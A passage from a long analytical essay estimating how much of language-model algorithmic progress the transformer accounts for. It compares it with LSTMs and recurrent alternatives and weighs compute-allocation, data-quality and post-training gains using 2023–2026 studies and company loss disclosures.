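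The range of 485× to 35,860× is therefore more realistic, but it still leaves great uncertainty about how much compute the transformer saved. The transformer's log share varies much less. If the other gains are held fixed and the transformer accounts for the whole change, its log share is about 64% at the bottom of the range and 78% at the top.

Another way to test the result is to use the difference in exponents from a different study. In Droppo and Elibol's speech models, the transformer's exponent was 18% higher than the LSTM's, compared with 33% here for the Retro Transformer. The formulas give a 29× gain at 10¹⁷ FLOP. Extrapolating from that point with the smaller difference gives about 240× at the 2023 budget, compared with the team's estimate of 1,309×. After the correction for how developers divided their compute, the transformer's own gain would be around 65×, and its share about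 65%.

The floor has less influence, although a value other than 1.9 would bend all the curves. If the losses at 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP are right but the floor is 1.5, the gain in step 3 falls from 1,400× to about 900×. With a floor of 2.3, it rises to about 2,700×.

### Small models and well-chosen settings

It is harder to know whether a power law fitted to such small models describes large ones. Kaplan and colleagues' poor advice about model size shows the risk. Later researchers traced it to the small scale of the experiments, the omission of the embedding parameters, and a warm-up period (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises) that was too long for small models. Gundlach and colleagues count all the parameters and scale the warm-up to the length of training, which avoids the last two problems, but they cannot avoid the problem of small scale. As a model becomes wider, the parameters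 for its vocabulary make up a smaller share of the total, so a large LSTM has a different mix of components from the ones they trained.

Their transformers also improve slowly. They note that their exponent is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found in 2024 with the same tokenizer and similar data, but well below the 0.154 of Hoffmann and colleagues, who used other data and a different tokenizer. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a reducible loss of about 0.3, compared with 0.8 for the Retro Transformer. The texts differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to doubt that the curve fitted to small models holds for large ones. If large transformers do better than the curve predicts and large LSTMs do not, the estimated gain is too low.

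The experiment's other weak point is its hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. The team acknowledges that a "golden" set could shrink the gap or even change the way it grows. For example, in their own work they found it almost impossible to scale up a transformer with stochastic gradient descent at batch sizes above 128, and researchers had long thought the method inherently inferior to Adam for transformers. But Srećković and colleagues found in 2025 that the right settings nearly closed the difference between the two methods.

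This problem is especially likely to affect LSTMs because researchers have published very little on how to scale them. The field took several years to find good scaling rules for transformers. If the LSTM's settings become less suitable as it grows, its exponent will look worse than it is, and the extrapolation will overstate the transformer's advantage. Tuning both architectures equally within the experiment cannot make up for the years of earlier work on scaling transformers.

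### The first version of the paper

The figures changed noticeably between the two versions. In the first, the gap between the LSTM and the Modern Transformer was 6.28× at a loss of 5.3 and 26× at a loss of 4.4, both slightly smaller than in the revision. The extrapolated gains were larger:

| | First version, 2023 | First version, 2025 | Revised version, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 725× | 846× | 352× |
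| Better division of compute | 3.7× | nearly 10× | 3.7× |
| Total | 6,930× | 21,400× | 3,360× |
| Transformer's log share | 74% | 68% | 72% |

Small corrections to the fits halved the total for 2023 but moved the transformer's share by only two percentage points. Many readers will know the older total of 6,930×, which Gundlach and colleagues still give in the abstract listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In the revised paper's abstract, they give no total and write only that they can account for the majority of the gains. The 22,000× of Ho and colleagues is 6.5 times the new total, compared with about three times the old one. Gundlach and colleagues had suggested that better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations might explain the remainder, which is now larger.

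In the first version, the transformer's gain rises only from 725× to 846× between 2023 and 2025, although the compute of notable models grew about 4.2-fold a year. The correction in step 4 keeps the rise small. The old way of dividing compute becomes more wasteful as budgets grow, and this waste cancels much of the transformer's growing advantage. The team credits the improvement from removing this waste to the new way of dividing compute, not to the transformer.

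Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary from August 2026, uses the first version to estimate the gain from better algorithms without the growth in compute. If developers had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155× instead of 21,400×, and algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that smaller gain would still have come from the switch to the transformer.

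### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models account for the largest single gain in the 2.6× for other innovations, but the team did not train any. In these models, a layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. This allows the model to have many more parameters without more computation per token. Routers are difficult to train well in very small models because they tend to send too many tokens to some experts and too few to others.

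Gundlach and colleagues instead estimated from the literature that the gain is at most 2×. Riquelme and colleagues (2021) reported slightly less for image models, and comparisons at equal compute by He (2024) suggested substantially less. Muennighoff and colleagues (2024) found larger gains, but without a controlled comparison at equal compute.

Forethought argues that this estimate is too low and that the gain grows with scale, as the transformer's does. It cites *Towards Greater Leverage*, which estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, which estimates 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. In the revised paper, Gundlach and colleagues accept that gains from newer ways of scaling the number of experts may grow with scale, but say these methods fall outside the period they study. That answer is fair for a total that ends in 2023, but weaker for the 2025 total in their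 first version.

Replacing the 2× with 7× would raise the 2023 total to about 11,800× and reduce the transformer's share from 72% to 63%. With 20×, the total would be 33,600× and the share 56%.

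## Whether the LSTM is the right comparison

Any estimate of the transformer's contribution depends on what developers would have used without it. The 72% share assumes that they would have kept training a plain one-layer LSTM, even with 2023 budgets. If recurrent networks would have improved, the comparison overstates the transformer's contribution. But both main studies measure compute in operations, which understates the contribution because it leaves out how much faster a transformer trains.

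### How much tuning improved the LSTM

LSTMs were still getting much better in 2017, with almost no change to their basic design. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) used an automated search to choose the learning rate, the amounts of dropout and a few other settings for several recurrent designs. A 2014 LSTM with 10 million parameters had a perplexity of 82.7 on Penn Treebank. The paper's LSTM of the same size reached 59.6, and beat the published results of two newer designs with more than twice as many parameters (65.4 and 64.0).

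The improvement from 82.7 to 59.6 is a 7.4% drop in loss, which is more than the 5.4% that Ho and colleagues attribute to the transformer. Besides tuning, the 2017 model benefited from using a single embedding table for its input and output, which lowered perplexity by about 6 points, and from newer kinds of dropout. But tuning alone could make a large difference. On WikiText-2, an LSTM with settings chosen for Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 83.2, while one of the same size with settings chosen for WikiText-2 had 69.1.

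These gains would not fully carry over to the controlled experiment, because many of the settings that Melis and colleagues tuned control memorisation, which was not a risk there. Still, they ran about 1,500 trials to tune a single four-layer model, whereas Gundlach and colleagues tuned only the learning rate for each architecture. The latter acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) warns that scaling such settings incorrectly worsens the fitted scaling law, so it fits a separate training recipe for each architecture.

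The choice of a single layer has better support. The two-layer LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues tried had a higher loss and improved more slowly with compute. Melis and colleagues also found one layer best at 10 million parameters. At 24 million, however, four layers did best on Penn Treebank (58.3, compared with 59.5 for one layer), and one and two layers tied on WikiText-2, so the best depth may increase with model size.

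This matters because the extrapolation goes so far. To match the 2023 transformer, the LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 20 training tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 390 billion parameters. An LSTM layer of width d has about 8d² parameters, so a single layer with that many parameters would have a hidden state of about 220,000 numbers. That is more than 500 times as wide as any LSTM in the experiment, and nobody with that budget would build such a model.

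A more basic objection is that the methods of 2014 cannot meaningfully be run at the budgets of 2025. On this view, a compute multiplier makes sense only if both methods can be trained on the same data, with each budget divided in the best way, and compared on a measure that still matters. A small modern model may match an old one on an old benchmark with far less compute, but the same technique may do nothing for today's largest models. The controlled experiment meets these conditions at small scale, but the 352× gain for 2023 compares transformers to LSTMs that nobody has trained.

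### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

Recurrent networks kept improving after 2017, and several recent ones compete with transformers. Most of these can be trained in parallel because their memory update is linear: the new state is the old state multiplied by one quantity, plus a second quantity. Both quantities depend only on the current input, whereas an LSTM's gates also depend on the previous hidden state. Two linear updates in a row are equivalent to a single update of the same kind, so the hardware can combine neighbouring pairs of steps, then pairs of pairs, and process 1,024 steps in about ten rounds.

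xLSTM is the closest relative of the LSTM among these designs. The version that developers have scaled up stores its memory in a table. Each token writes a key and a value into the table, gates control how much of the old content to keep, and a query reads the result. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared this version with transformers modelled on Meta's Llama 2. They trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 transformers with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The top of this compute range is above the 2023 budget in the LSTM experiment, so the comparison requires no extrapolation.

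The xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer for the same compute throughout the range, but its loss fell slightly more slowly as compute increased. At 22 tokens per parameter, the total loss fell with an exponent of 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer, so the xLSTM's compute advantage would shrink by about 13% with every tenfold increase in compute. The transformer's exponent was also slightly higher at the four other token-to-parameter ratios tested for both.

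Beck and colleagues include developers of xLSTM, and they trained both architectures with a recipe derived from an earlier xLSTM. Most of their passages were 8,192 tokens long, and attention takes a lot of compute at that length. They say the main reason for the result is that an xLSTM uses less compute to combine information across tokens, so the same total compute can train a larger model.

Another comparison comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that develops the Olmo language models. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, compared a transformer, a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet, and a hybrid in which every fourth layer uses attention and the others are recurrent. They trained each at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and recorded the loss after five different amounts of data. Their fitted parameter and data exponents imply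 these compute exponents:

| Architecture | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Implied compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.115 |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.111 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.101 |

The transformer's compute exponent was 14% higher than the purely recurrent model's, and the Retro Transformer's was 33% higher than the LSTM's. The transformer had the higher exponent in both studies, but Merrill and colleagues found the differences between their architectures too small to distinguish statistically.

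The hybrid's advantage is clearer. When they gave all three architectures the same exponents, the hybrid's coefficient for data was 12% lower than the transformer's. They project from their fits that a transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid, which matched a very similar transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens.

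### Old recurrent cells in new networks

Gated DeltaNet and xLSTM have much larger memories than the LSTMs of 2017, so their success doesn't show that older designs could have kept up. Two other studies come closer to testing this by putting old recurrent cells into modern networks. In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) included the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler 2014 relative of the LSTM. They trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens and changed only the part that combines information across tokens. *ParaRNN* used simplified versions of the LSTM and the GRU that update each entry of the memory separately from the others.

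The table gives perplexities from both studies. They are comparable only within a column because the texts and tokens differ. Mamba-2 is another recent design with a linear recurrence.

| Model | Mishra and colleagues, 410 million parameters | Mishra and colleagues, 7 billion, mixture of experts | *ParaRNN*, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 23.32 | 14.94 | 9.55 |
| GRU | 25.80 | 14.80 | 9.19 (simplified) |
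| LSTM | not included | not included | 9.16 (simplified) |
| Mamba-2 | 22.93 | 13.73 | 8.62 |

The GRU was clearly worse than the transformer in the smaller network and about equal in the larger one. In *ParaRNN*, both old cells did slightly better than the transformer. At about 20 tokens per parameter, those models would have used about 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP each. On the curves fitted to the small models, a plain LSTM would need about 2,600 times as much compute to match a modern transformer trained with that budget.

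The difference probably lies in the rest of the network. The models in *ParaRNN* keep a transformer's many layers and feed-forward stages and replace only the attention. They also add two components from Mamba, a gate and a short convolution that blends each token with its nearest neighbours. The LSTM in the controlled experiment had one recurrent layer, with no feed-forward stages, convolution or added gate. The gain measured there may therefore come more from the layered structure that arrived with attention than from attention itself.

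These results have weaknesses too. Mishra and colleagues used one learning-rate schedule for every architecture, which may have suited the transformer badly. The researchers in both studies set out to promote recurrent networks, so they had less reason to look for the best possible transformer.

Perplexity can also obscure differences in recall, which is what attention does best. When Merrill and colleagues tested models on recalling one entry from a list, the transformer was almost always right, while the recurrent model's accuracy fell to 68% with 128 entries. The transformer did much worse at tracking a series of changes, which the recurrent model handled easily. Mishra and colleagues found that older recurrent cells such as the GRU scored about 20 points lower on retrieval tasks than even the newer recurrent models Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet.

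They blame the size of the memory. In an LSTM or GRU, the number of recurrent parameters grows with the square of the hidden state's length, so enlarging the state takes many more parameters. A memory arranged as a table holds far more for the same number of parameters, and attention keeps every earlier token. Attention thus seems valuable mainly for exact recall, and the success of the hybrid suggests that a model needs it in only some of its layers.

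### Designs that might have replaced the transformer

The recent recurrent models depend heavily on work that followed the transformer. They use its arrangement of layers, take their keys, values and queries from attention, and rely on optimiser settings, scaling rules and filtered web text that researchers developed largely for transformers. Using the xLSTM as the comparison would give the transformer almost no credit, even though the xLSTM might not exist without it.

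Comparing the transformer with the plain LSTM has the opposite problem, because it leaves out any improvements researchers would otherwise have made to the LSTM. Some of the necessary ideas already existed. The LSTMs of Melis and colleagues had connections that skip layers, which also help deep transformers to train. Merrill and colleagues trace recurrent networks that can be trained in parallel back to 2017, the year of the transformer, and *ParaRNN* cites a similar simplified LSTM from 2018. Without attention, researchers would probably have put more effort into these designs. No training experiment can show how quickly they would have caught up, so we can only guess.

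### Idle hardware

Operation counts can leave out a considerable amount of time. If a developer trains an LSTM on D tokens in batches of B passages, each layer has to take D/B consecutive steps just to read the text. With 100 billion tokens and 1,024 passages per batch, as in the experiments of Mishra and colleagues, that is about 98 million steps. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would require 1.4 billion steps at the same batch size. Buying more processors doesn't reduce the number of steps unless the batches also grow, and beyond some size, larger batches stop helping the model learn faster.

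Each step also uses the hardware poorly. Mishra and colleagues explain that a graphics processor divides a large multiplication among many small processing units. In a recurrent network, other units need each unit's results at the next step, so the processor has to write the results to its main memory and read them back. Some programs avoid this by keeping smaller blocks of the network's memory on one unit, but they have to process 16 passages at a time to use the fastest circuits. If there is room for only four, three quarters of the operations in the recurrence are wasted on padding.

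The time lost depends greatly on the software. *ParaRNN* reports that its parallel method runs up to 665 times as fast as a naive program that runs the steps one by one. Mishra and colleagues doubt that such methods are practical for large models, because they use a lot of memory unless the recurrent cell is greatly simplified. Yet their training runs, which included ordinary GRUs, each took 14 to 20 hours on 32 or 64 recent graphics processors. With modern software and large batches, step-by-step training can evidently be tolerable at this scale. Developers in 2017, though, had slower processors and less specialised programs.

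Correcting for idle hardware would raise the transformer's share slightly. Suppose an LSTM leaves idle three quarters of the processor time that a transformer would use. Measured in processor time, the 352× gain becomes about 1,400×, and the total of 3,360× becomes about 13,400×. The transformer's log share rises from 72% to 76%. If the LSTM took ten times as long as the transformer, the share would be 78%.

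### Compute that others paid for

As Ho and colleagues acknowledge, the transformer may also have contributed to the growth in compute. A developer who can't finish a training run in a reasonable time has no use for a larger budget. The 9.6× gain that Ho and colleagues attribute to the transformer is only 9.5% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If the transformer were also responsible for a tenfold increase in physical compute, its share of all progress would be 19%, and for a thousandfold increase it would be 39%.

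There is no good way to choose among these figures. Chips became cheaper and faster for reasons unrelated to language models, and companies decided how much to spend on them. Convolutional translation systems such as ConvS2S could already be trained in parallel, so the transformer was not the only way to do this. An architecture that can use a large budget also brings no improvement until someone provides the money. If neither the architecture nor the spending would have produced the improvement alone, any division of the credit between them is a convention.

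The 72% share already includes some credit to the transformer for this spending, because the gain it is based on grows with the compute that developers could afford. Crediting the transformer separately for the growth in compute would partly count the same effect twice.

### Longer contexts

The comparison also depends on how much preceding text is available to the models. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* attributes the transformer's better scaling to its use of long contexts, citing Kaplan and colleagues' finding that LSTMs fall behind on later tokens. If that explanation is right, the controlled experiment missed much of the transformer's advantage because its passages were only 128 tokens long.

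However, the experiment may exaggerate the transformer's advantage, because each update to the LSTM took account of only 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from connections anywhere in the 128-token passage. An LSTM trained on the full passage might have done better, but would have needed more memory. The 32-token limit is reasonable in a reconstruction of 2017 methods (Melis and colleagues used 35), but the architecture doesn't require it.

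Attention also takes more compute per token in longer passages. In a standard transformer layer of width d, comparing tokens across a passage of T tokens increases the layer's compute by a fraction of about T/(12d). For the widest models in the LSTM experiment, with d = 256 and T = 128, the increase is 4%. At a width of 4,096, it is 17% for passages of 8,192 tokens and 33% for passages of 16,384. A recurrent layer uses the same compute per token at any passage length. Consistent with this, Beck and colleagues found that the xLSTM's advantage grew as they lengthened the passages from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens.

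Long contexts do not require attention in every layer either. After both models had further training on long texts by the same method, the hybrid model of Merrill and colleagues scored 76.9 on a test with 64,000 tokens of context, and the comparable transformer scored 70.9. At 4,000 tokens, the transformer led 95.8 to 92.8.

Ho and colleagues roughly calculate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60% as large as the reduction from better algorithms. If their measured trend includes this entire gain, and if all of it is due to the transformer, the transformer's share of algorithmic progress rises from 23% to between 33% and 83%. The top of that range is above the 72% from the controlled experiment. Both assumptions favor the transformer. Longer contexts also required more memory and faster attention software, and an LSTM would have gained something from longer passages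 too, without needing more computation per token.

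## Gains made after the transformer

Developers kept making large gains after they adopted the transformer. They split compute better between model size and the amount of training text, gathered better text, and later added reasoning training after pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict tokens. The larger these later gains were, the smaller the transformer's share of total progress.

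### Dividing compute between parameters and text

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows as training compute to the power 0.73. By that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, so that ten times the compute calls for roughly 3.2 times as much of each. They tested this by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model from the same company. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters, was trained on more than four times as much text, and outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

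The corrected Chinchilla formula gives an estimate of how much compute was wasted by the old balance between model size and training data. It puts Gopher's reducible loss at 0.181, while the best balance would have reached 0.160 with the same compute. A well-balanced model could have matched Gopher with half the compute, a 2× gain. The same calculation gives a 1.6× gain for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

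Ho and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla scaling gave a gain of 2× to 4× for the largest models of their time, which is 7 to 14% of their 22,000× total on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 3.7× at the 2023 budget, or 16% of their own total. The two studies roughly agree about this gain, although they disagree widely about the transformer. Some of the remaining difference may come from the slope of the loss curve. Gopher's reducible loss was 13% above the best possible, which corresponds to a gain of 2× with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.18 but 4× with the exponent of 0.089 that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

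The gain grows with scale because the old rule's error builds up. Suppose that the two rules recommend the same model at some starting budget. As the budget grows, a developer who follows the 2020 rule chooses a model that is increasingly too large and has too little text:

| Budget, relative to the starting point | Excess size of the model under the old rule | Gain from the better balance |
|---|---|---|
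| 10× | 1.6× | 1.1× |
| 100× | 2.7× | 1.4× |
| 1,000× | 4.5× | 2.2× |
| 10,000× | 7.4× | 3.8× |
| 100,000× | 12× | 7.5× |

These figures, which come from the corrected Chinchilla formula, help explain why Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 3.7× for 2023 and nearly 10× for 2025 in the first version of their paper. The compute of notable models grew about 18-fold between those two years, and by the table's calculation that increase would raise a gain of 3.8× to about 9×.

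The 2025 figure assumes that, without the work of Hoffmann and colleagues, developers would have followed the 2020 rule for another three years, wasting a growing share of their budgets. Someone would probably have noticed the waste before then. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, describes the change as correcting one mistake in settings that developers otherwise kept close to optimal. If that is right, part of the gain reverses a loss that began in 2020, and it's debatable whether a total that starts in 2015 should count that part as progress.

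Developers have since moved away from the 2022 rule too. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers train them on far more text than the rule recommends, up to 100 times as much for their size according to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). By the Chinchilla formula, a model trained at 100 times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters needs about five times as much training compute as a model trained at the optimal ratio to reach the same loss. Developers have in effect given up much of the possible saving in training compute to make their models cheaper to use.

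### Better text and better model recipes

Patel and Han tried to separate improvements in data from improvements in models between 2019 and 2025. For each year they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and cover changes to the optimiser, position encodings, normalisation, activation functions and initial parameter values. The collections begin with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 they include UltraFineWeb, which draws on much larger scrapes of the web and filters them with more sophisticated methods.

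Patel and Han then trained recipes from different years on text from different years, with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. Comparing the models' loss on one fixed text would have been unfair because their training data varied.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0× gain and better model recipes gave a 3.7× gain (unrelated to the 3.7× for rebalancing). The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since a formula that adds one effect for the data and one for the recipe explains 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, they come to about 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year, and data then accounts for about two thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale.

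GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the 3.7× figure covers only later refinements and leaves out the switch from LSTMs. The result is consistent with a large gain from the transformer, but not with any account in which the transformer and its refinements explain nearly all the progress. The 3,360× total of Gundlach and colleagues includes no gain from better text.

Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so Patel and Han repeated runs with different random starting points. The scores may also be biased towards newer data. Some modern filters use a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model's performance. If the people who build these filters measure performance with similar multiple-choice tests, part of the 12.0× is a gain at answering those questions and would not appear in the loss on ordinary text.

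The models were also small. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough for about 290 million parameters and 5.8 billion tokens. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for larger models, which have the capacity to learn mediocre text along with the good. Strict filtering can hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model has to train on it dozens of times.

On the other hand, a developer limited to the text of 2019 would lose more at a budget of 10²² FLOP than at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The same rule calls for about 180 billion tokens at the larger budget, which is 20 passes through OpenWebText, while a single pass is enough at the smaller one. It is unclear which of these effects is stronger at large scale, and the experiment could not test this.

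The 3.7× figure probably understates the importance of model recipes, for a reason Patel and Han give. Larger training runs tend to fail because the parameter updates explode or vanish, memory runs out, or training becomes too slow to finish. Much research on models has gone into removing these obstacles, for instance through better placement of normalisation, mixture-of-experts designs and FlashAttention. This work lets researchers use more compute, but it may save little compute in runs small enough to succeed without it.

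The study also relies on publicly available recipes and text. The leading companies have their own recipes and text, and the balance there could be quite different. Patel and Han did not examine synthetic text, which the companies use widely.

### Text and design in larger models

Earlier estimates of the gain from better text were lower. Gundlach and colleagues took a figure of about 3× from other publications, a quarter of what Patel and Han found. The two figures cover different periods and text collections, and differences in the quality of the starting text may explain much of the gap.

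Some evidence on both text and design comes from models that took thousands of times more compute to train. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, partly to test Canon layers. These are small additions to a transformer that blend each token with the three before it. At 8 billion parameters, a transformer with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer tokens to match the ordinary transformer's best result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. That is a gain of about 1.4× in token efficiency, and the layers added less than 0.2% to the parameters.

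This gain had been hard to see in an earlier test of models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, where careful tuning removed most differences between architectures. That test used about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per model, nearly 80 times the largest compute budget in Patel and Han's experiment, which could therefore easily have missed improvements of this kind.

Text still made a clear difference at the larger scale. Allen-Zhu cites a comparison by Nvidia of models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on 1 trillion tokens. Training on Nemotron-CC, which combines filtering with passages rewritten by a language model, gave an average score 3 points above DCLM, the collection from the DataComp-LM project, and 7 points above FineWeb-Edu. Canon layers added 0.8 to 1.5 points to the average of a somewhat different set of benchmarks. All three collections are recent and heavily filtered,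 so the difference between them is smaller than the difference between 2019 text and 2025 text. Nvidia's runs took almost 5,000 times the compute of the largest ones by Patel and Han, so the value of good text is unlikely to vanish as models grow.

Another of Allen-Zhu's results allows a rough check on the 12.0×. The 8-billion-parameter transformer with Canon layers matched Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size on ten benchmarks after training on one fifteenth as many tokens. If Canon layers account for 1.4× of that saving, better text and tuning account for the remaining 10× or so. However, Meta's model had trained on so much text for its size that extra tokens barely improved it, so a slight improvement in quality looks like a huge saving in tokens.

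### What pre-training loss misses

Both main studies cover only pre-training, but much of the recent progress came after that stage. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI used this method to train o1 and o3 to work through long chains of reasoning before answering. In 2025, Anson Ho and a colleague, Berg, estimated that reasoning models brought a gain of about 10×. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a similar gain of 9.6× for the transformer, but they based that figure on loss rather than performance on tasks.

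Loss barely registers the change. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared pre-training loss with scores on a capability index. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. These are the figures for OpenAI's models, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
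|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a distinctly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost equal losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

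Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured this more systematically, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and the perplexity of the pre-trained model it was built on. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%) was not reflected in pre-training loss. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text instead of code. Ivanov is unsure whether it also holds for the leading companies' private models.

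Not all of these gains come from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that heavier use of reinforcement learning, models that write out their reasoning, and more compute used while answering all arrived within a few months of each other. A model that uses more compute on each answer can score higher without being more efficient.

Estimates that include training after pre-training can be far higher than the roughly 3× a year that Ho and colleagues found. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the lowest training compute used to reach an existing level of capability falls. This may be much faster than progress at the frontier, since a developer who is catching up can learn from the models ahead.

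### OpenAI's loss data

Pre-training itself sped up again in 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pre-training losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety limits (Pachocki, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

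METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the data two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The earlier line is a poor guide to the normal pace of improvement. Most of the fall before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released a few months apart, and GPT-4o and o3 improved on GPT-4 by less than 0.01. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pre-training differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The factor of seven therefore compares a rapid improvement with a long period in which OpenAI's pre-training hardly changed.

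In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this pattern arose because OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute within a few months. If so, the research advanced at an ordinary pace, but its results appeared all at once.

The measurement may contribute too. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz is concerned that the figures might not correct for a tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change could distort the earlier part of the curve but not the break in 2026. Other critics think newer models do well because their training includes more code. Ivanov's results for downloadable models are some evidence against this, since perplexities on code and web text rose and fell together.

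It is also odd that the loss data break from their earlier trend while two broader measures of capability do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that, to explain this, METR hypothesized in a later note that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

Losses and release dates alone cannot show whether a model improved because of a new architecture, more compute, better training text or better settings. Converting the fall in loss into a compute-equivalent gain would also require the loss floor and scaling exponent for OpenAI's code sample, and the compute each model used.

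### Anthropic's account of recent progress

Anthropic released some information about compute on 4 December. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and outside estimates had usually been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who also worked on the 2020 scaling-law study, similarly said that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms and not only from more compute.

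This testimony is valuable because companies normally keep their training compute secret. It also suggests that algorithms contributed more than the 42% of growth in effective compute implied by Ho and colleagues' estimates for 2014 to 2023. But a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 170 times what Chinchilla used in 2022, so the testimony doesn't show that compute stopped mattering. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which makes sense if researchers need it to find and test better algorithms.

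Kaplan's claim is about algorithmic progress as a whole, and McCandlish also contrasts algorithms with compute without singling out architecture. Neither statement can change the estimate of how much the transformer contributed. Anthropic's loss curve does not help either. Because each company measures loss on its own code, outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels, as oaoage notes.

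Companies' internal figures for algorithmic progress probably exclude the gain from moving to transformers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests that a company would naturally measure its yearly gain against its own algorithms from the year before. If both years' algorithms use transformers, the architecture's advantage over the LSTM cancels out, however large it has become.

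## How the share depends on the total, the period and the baseline

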